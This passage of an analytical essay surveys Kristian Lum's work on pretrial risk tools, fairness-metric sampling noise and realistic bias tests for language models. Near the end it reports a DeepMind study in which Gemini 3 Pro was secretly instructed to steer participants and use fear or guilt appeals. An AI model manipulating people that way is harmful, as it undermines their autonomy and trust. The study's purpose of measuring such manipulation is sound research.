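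She had the main result right, judging by a later version, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024). But Kentucky judges could already see from risk scores whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright compared those defendants with high-risk ones, who got no recommendation, across about 142,000 cases. The recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the rates for white and Black defendants had been about the same.

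Most of the racial gap came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less often. When Albright allowed for each judge's response to the law, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed counties may have felt that the recommendation protected them less from political criticism if a released defendant committed a crime. The 2025 version of Albright's paper focuses on the overall effect of recommendations and leaves race out of its main findings.

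Whether this counts as "worse" depends on the comparison. The racial gap widened, but Black defendants also became more likely to be released without paying bail. The new system failed if the only goal was equality between groups, but many of the defendants would probably prefer it to the old one. Lum's example supports her view that designers are responsible for how judges use a tool, but it is weak evidence that Kentucky should not have used one.

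It also shows why a law that covered only fully automatic decisions would miss most court tools. In a 2021 essay for MIT Technology Review, which Albright cites, Lum and Rumman Chowdhury discussed a bill in Congress whose definition includes any computational process that "facilitates human decision making". They argued for regulating systems by their impact instead of their technical complexity. That would ease the problem with record linkage, because a regulator could restrict how a security service uses the method and still allow HRDAG to use it to count deaths.

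### Are flawed tools better than flawed judges?

Lum had discussed the limits of using software to correct judges in *Limitations of mitigating judicial bias with machine learning* (2017), a comment in Nature Human Behaviour. The case for trying is still strong, because judges make many mistakes. Ludwig and Mullainathan collected the evidence in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021). In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win. One study attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants to racial discrimination.

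The best-known estimate of what software could do instead comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained an algorithm on bail cases and simulated courts following it. This could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without raising crime, while also reducing racial disparities. The judges had released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk.

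Courts had assigned cases to judges at random, so the team filled in the missing outcomes for defendants jailed by strict judges with those of similar people released by lenient ones. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the team tested a range of assumptions. This is a much better comparison than most, but it is still a simulation, and it assumes that judges follow the system's recommendations.

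Judges often don't follow the recommendations of risk assessment tools. The median judge in Kentucky granted release without money bail to only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). In the first randomised field trial of such advice, judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) 70% of the time, but their decisions were no more or less accurate than those of judges who did not see them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports this result and concludes that these tools have had modest effects at most. An analysis in the review found the PSA harsher than unaided judges in recommending cash bail. However, the trial found no significant difference by race, so it does not support the fear that adding a tool generally makes judges less fair.

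Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that many court algorithms have done badly, but say the algorithms fail "because of shoddy construction". In their view, people chose the wrong outcome to predict, ignored what the data left out, or forgot that a human would make the final decision. They argue that such faults are easier to find and fix in software than in a judge's mind. Both men helped write the 2018 bail study, and New York's Criminal Justice Agency funded the development of a city algorithm that they discuss.

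The overbooking study partly supports Ludwig and Mullainathan. San Francisco's problem came less from the PSA's predictions than from the rules that let a charge override them, and designers can change rules. By 2020, the PSA's owner had turned the automatic overrides into optional guidance. But this was a weak control, because no jurisdiction had to adopt the revision and San Francisco was still using the old version. Ludwig and Mullainathan also complain that regulation gives builders and buyers weak incentives to get these choices right. They want better tools and better rules together, whereas Lum would have developers wait for the controls.

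### "What is better than both?"

Lipton raised the comparison with judges on the 2020 panel and said it deserved to be taken seriously. Lum agreed that it was relevant but thought it left out too much. It limits a court to the status quo or the status quo plus a predictive model, when the court could also change its policies or the law. "Yes, but what is better than both?" she asked. Raji added that Californians had just faced a similar false choice in a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment.

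The reply works against a particular tool only if someone names an alternative and shows that it does better on what the tool was meant to improve. Missed court dates are a promising place to look, because they were the main outcome that Kleinberg and colleagues counted as crime, and courts can address them with the reminders and transport described in Lum's earlier work on the decision space. Her bail study gives a reason to stop using money bail, since bail itself produces guilty pleas, but it did not test whether more people would miss court or commit crimes without money bail.

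The alternative also has to be politically possible. If a legislature will not end money bail for ten years, a decent tool might keep people out of jail in the meantime. A better policy is a reason to reject a tool only if a court can't have both. To make that case, Lum needs it to be true that improving the tool uses up the money or political will for larger reforms. She raised this possibility in her Band-Aid question, but none of her pretrial studies measures it.

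The evidence from Kentucky is mixed. The 2011 law changed policy and relied on a risk tool to decide whom to recommend for release. The tool did not block reform there, and legislators may have needed it to reassure voters that the law would not favour dangerous people. But the prediction may have added little. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), 90% of cases already had a low or moderate score just before the law passed. A recommendation to release everyone without money bail would have covered only another 10% of cases and needed no algorithm.

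## Is Lum a technical fairness researcher or a critic of the field?

Lum has written papers that improve fairness measurement and papers that argue against relying on it. Some do both, including one she wrote with two colleagues at Twitter.

### When noise looks like bias

A fairness metric is harder to compare across 40 combinations of race and age than between two large groups. Software packages therefore reduce the results to one number, such as the gap between the best and worst groups or the variance across all of them. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six of these summaries, including ones used in Microsoft's and IBM's fairness software, and found that all six exaggerated the differences between groups.

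The cause is sampling noise. A model's measured accuracy for a group depends partly on who happened to be in the test data, which pushes some groups' results up and others down. The summaries count that luck as disparity. For the variance, the size of the error is known:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

If a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people, the true variance in accuracy between groups is zero. But each group's measured accuracy has a sampling variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the expected observed variance between groups is also 0.0032. This is a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, even though the model is equally accurate for every group. The gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracies would typically be nearly 30 points.

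The correction estimates each group's sampling variance, averages the estimates and subtracts the result from the observed variance. Lum and her co-authors report zero if the answer is negative. William Cochran introduced this formula in 1954 for a different problem, and they adapted it to the bootstrap, a common way of calculating uncertainty. The bootstrap draws repeated random samples from the data, which adds a second layer of noise, so they subtract roughly twice as much. In their simulation of 100 groups with equal accuracy, the usual 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

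They also trained a model on the Adult Income dataset, a standard benchmark drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, the model's true positive rate appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. With it, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

That result does not show that the model worked equally well for everyone. The oldest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people, and the true positive rate counts only the high earners among them. The model could fail badly for that group without anyone being able to tell. A single summary can also hide a failure that is easy to see in the full results. If the model were 80% accurate for 99 groups and 40% accurate for the last, the true variance would be 0.0016, a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, even though the model would be half as accurate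 for the last group as for the others.

Lum and her co-authors end the paper by warning that small measured disparities "do not guarantee that the system is fair". They compare guaranteeing fairness to claiming that a computer system is completely secure. They add that the measurements cannot show whether a disparity is acceptable, or whether the analyst compared the right groups.

### From trick tests to realistic use

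Language models are harder to test because people use the same model for many tasks. Developers have often relied on short, standard benchmarks. Google and Anthropic, for example, tested earlier models with one called BBQ and described a lower score as a reduction in bias.

Lum and four co-authors call these benchmarks "trick tests" because researchers contrive the scenarios to draw out a stereotype. They propose the RUTEd evaluation (pronounced "rooted") instead, a bias test grounded in Realistic Use and Tangible Effects. Lum, Anthis and colleagues posted the first results as a preprint in 2024 and published an expanded study in *Bias in Language Models* in 2025.

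In the published study, the short test gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measures how likely the next word is to be male or female. The realistic tests ask for longer pieces of writing about the same 40 occupations: a bedtime story, a fictional user of the kind that product designers invent, and an exercise for someone learning English. The researchers generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and counted the pronouns. They then calculated three metrics:

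- Neutrality is the average gap between male and female results for each occupation, whichever way it leans.
- Skew is the overall lean towards men, so it is negative if the model favours women.
- Stereotype is how much more often the gender matches the majority in that occupation than goes against it.

Half the occupations are mostly male and half mostly female. A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1 on neutrality, 0 on skew and 1 on stereotype. A model that made every character a woman would also score 1 on neutrality, but −1 on skew and 0 on stereotype.

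The preprint covered seven models, including three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The middle size looked least biased on all three short tests, but it was least biased in only 2 of the 9 realistic comparisons. Choosing at random would give 3. The published version added two models and replaced one of the short tests, and the count was exactly 3. The researchers could run the short test on only seven of the nine models, and among those seven it did not identify the least biased model in any of the nine comparisons. The average rank correlation between short and realistic tests was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement.

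This is weak evidence that the short tests are useless. A benchmark that identified the right Llama model 60% of the time would still get three or fewer right out of nine about one time in ten, even if the comparisons were independent. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a significance test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The highest of the nine correlations was 0.57. The results do support the paper's more careful conclusion that nobody has yet shown the benchmarks to be reliable proxies for bias in real use.

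The study's method for choosing the least biased model also has a problem. For skew and stereotype, it chose the model with the lowest score, even when that score was below zero. A model that made every character female would therefore count as the least biased on skew. This rule may explain some of the apparent disagreement between tests.

Rewording the prompts gave better evidence against the short test. The researchers tried ten versions of the short prompt and ten of each writing task on the Llama models. The scores varied more between versions of the short prompt than between versions of any one writing task. A developer could get a noticeably different bias score by changing a few words, which is a serious fault in any benchmark.

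The study covers only two genders and one kind of stereotype, and all the models it tested are now several generations old. It did not test BBQ itself. Lum and her co-authors used their own prompts rather than ones from real users and did not measure tangible effects on people. They acknowledge that they fell short of their own ideal.

The results of their realistic tests were barely correlated, with averages between 0.04 and 0.18. If that holds more widely, a test of bedtime stories reveals little about bias in fictional users, and developers would need a separate test for each use. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion from theory in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*. They argue that each technical definition of fairness either does not extend to a general-purpose model or is infeasible to apply, largely because there are too many combinations of populations, uses and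 sensitive attributes. They still recommend testing in context, with AI helping to do it at scale, and setting standards for developers' responsibilities.

### Later evidence on test settings

Later research supports the claim that the setting of a test matters. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) used about 2,000 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. They asked three models to rate the tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African-American versions worse when shown each tweet alone, and the gap was larger when shown both together, as might happen when a model ranks job candidates. Extra training reduced the bias for some traits when tweets were shown alone, but the improvement did not consistently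 carry over to pairs. A developer who tested only single tweets could wrongly think the problem was fixed. Both settings were artificial, though, so the study does not test whether short benchmarks predict bias in real use.

In *StereoTales*, the AI testing company Giskard similarly criticizes BBQ and other standard tests for measuring how models respond to direct questions about stereotypes rather than what the models write in open-ended stories.

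Lum's newest work goes further by measuring effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study that Lum co-authored, reports experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Some discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side. For half of these people, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group read cards that made a one-sided case.

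In the policy conversations, the researchers found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the model's responses when it had been told to use them and 8.8% when it had not. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did, but the two did not differ significantly from each other in how often people changed their views or agreed to sign a petition, so counting manipulative responses would have been a poor way to measure the model's effect.

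The effects also varied by place and subject. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health, the model without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. This variation is the best support so far for Lum's view that evaluators should test models in context, although it concerns manipulation, not fairness. The stakes were also low, because participants risked only small bonuses and the researchers had invented the investment funds and supplements.

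### Where Lum differs from technical critics

Other statisticians have also found fault with fairness metrics. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued that unequal error rates are often a poor sign of unfair treatment. They favoured estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying a single threshold to everyone.

Suppose a court detains anyone with more than a 50% risk of re-arrest. In group A, 500 people have a 60% risk and 500 have a 20% risk. In group B, 200 have a 60% risk and 800 have a 20% risk. The court treats people with the same risk identically, but the false positive rate is 33% in group A and 11% in group B. To equalise the rates, it would have to release some people with a 60% risk or detain some with a 20% risk, purely because of their group.

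Lum agrees that equal error rates are not the same as fairness. But a single threshold is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. If police record 40% of offences in one group and 10% in the other, as in the earlier example, two people who are each 50% likely to offend would have recorded risks of 20% and 5%. A threshold of 10% would detain only the person from the first group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also warn about biased outcome data. They disagree with Lum mostly about where to start. They begin with a decision that someone has to make and ask how to make it well, while Lum, Mitchell and their coauthors first ask in their catalogue whether the court should be making that decision. The gap has since narrowed. In a 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three new coauthors argue for designing algorithms around their consequences in a particular setting, much as one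 would design a policy.

### Where Lum differs from structural critics

Structural critics question the institution or policy that a model serves, as well as the model's outputs. In *The Myth in the Methodology* (2018), Ben Green and Lily Hu argued that researchers who turn fairness into a mathematical property leave out the moral and political debate that gives the word its meaning. Lum and her co-authors make a similar point in their catalogue, but they still see a use for formal definitions, and Lum has kept developing such measures.

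Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has moved further from quantitative work. In a 2018 tutorial on 21 definitions of fairness, he argued that the variety reflects real differences in values and that researchers should not expect to find a single correct one. In his 2022 lecture *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination*, he argued that quantitative methods, as researchers currently use them, mostly justify the status quo and do more harm than good. One of his reasons is that statistical tests usually start by assuming no discrimination, so the burden of proof falls on those who allege it.

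Lum shares the worry about justifying the status quo, but her research does not support such a broad verdict. Some of her strongest evidence against the institutions she criticises is quantitative, including the finding that money bail produces guilty pleas. In *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2022), she and her co-authors reversed the usual approach to risk assessment by building a model that predicts a federal defendant's risk of an unusually long sentence from factors that should be legally irrelevant, such as race and the location of the court.

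Other scholars reject pretrial scoring outright. In 2019, 27 researchers signed a statement saying that pretrial risk assessment tools had serious flaws that technical changes could not fix, and recommended other reforms. Green reached a similar conclusion in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020). He argued that the tools create new opportunities for officials to use discretion rather than removing it, and may legitimise structural racism. Lum's overbooking study in San Francisco illustrates the first problem, since an officer's choice of charge could change the tool's recommendation. Yet she and her co-authors proposed safeguards instead of abolition, in line with her conditional view of when developers should not build a system.

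### Do better metrics make bad systems look legitimate?

Lum's structural critics could say that her technical work helps preserve systems she doubts. The 2022 correction best supports this charge because it makes measured disparities smaller, and a company could present an interval that includes zero as proof that its model is fair. Narayanan's point about the burden of proof also applies, because people in the smallest groups are the least able to show a statistically significant disparity.

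But leaving the error in place would not help those people much. A company that knows the usual summaries exaggerate disparities can dismiss a real one as noise. Developers who take false alarms seriously may make a model less accurate for everyone to fix a gap that does not exist. Some analysts avoid the noise by dropping small groups, which excludes people who may already be marginalised. Reporting the correction with its full interval, next to the results for each group, would make it harder to mistake missing evidence for evidence of fairness.

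The charge fits the language model research less well. The RUTEd study gives critics a reason to ask for better evidence when a company cites a good score on a short benchmark test as reassurance. Several of its authors worked at Google, and it tested Google's own models alongside others.

Lum's current job is harder to classify because she now measures the behaviour of AI models for a company that sells them. The manipulation study expands on tests that Google had already reported in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2026) noted that the research examined the model's general ability to manipulate, not the safeguards on its outputs. The team made its test materials public, so outsiders can repeat the work, but publishing a result doesn't mean the company would let it stop a release. If a company would release a model whatever the tests found, better tests could make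 the decision look more careful than it was.

Lum also works on who can refuse a system. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Artificial Intelligence* lists her as a member of a task force on AI, alongside an elected prosecutor and the Innocence Project's policy director. In March 2026, the task force published *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, a guide to help police, courts and prisons decide whether to use AI tools. It includes a "Protocol for Prohibited Systems" as well as advice on buying and monitoring tools. The guide is the work of the whole task force, not Lum alone, and agencies are free to ignore it.
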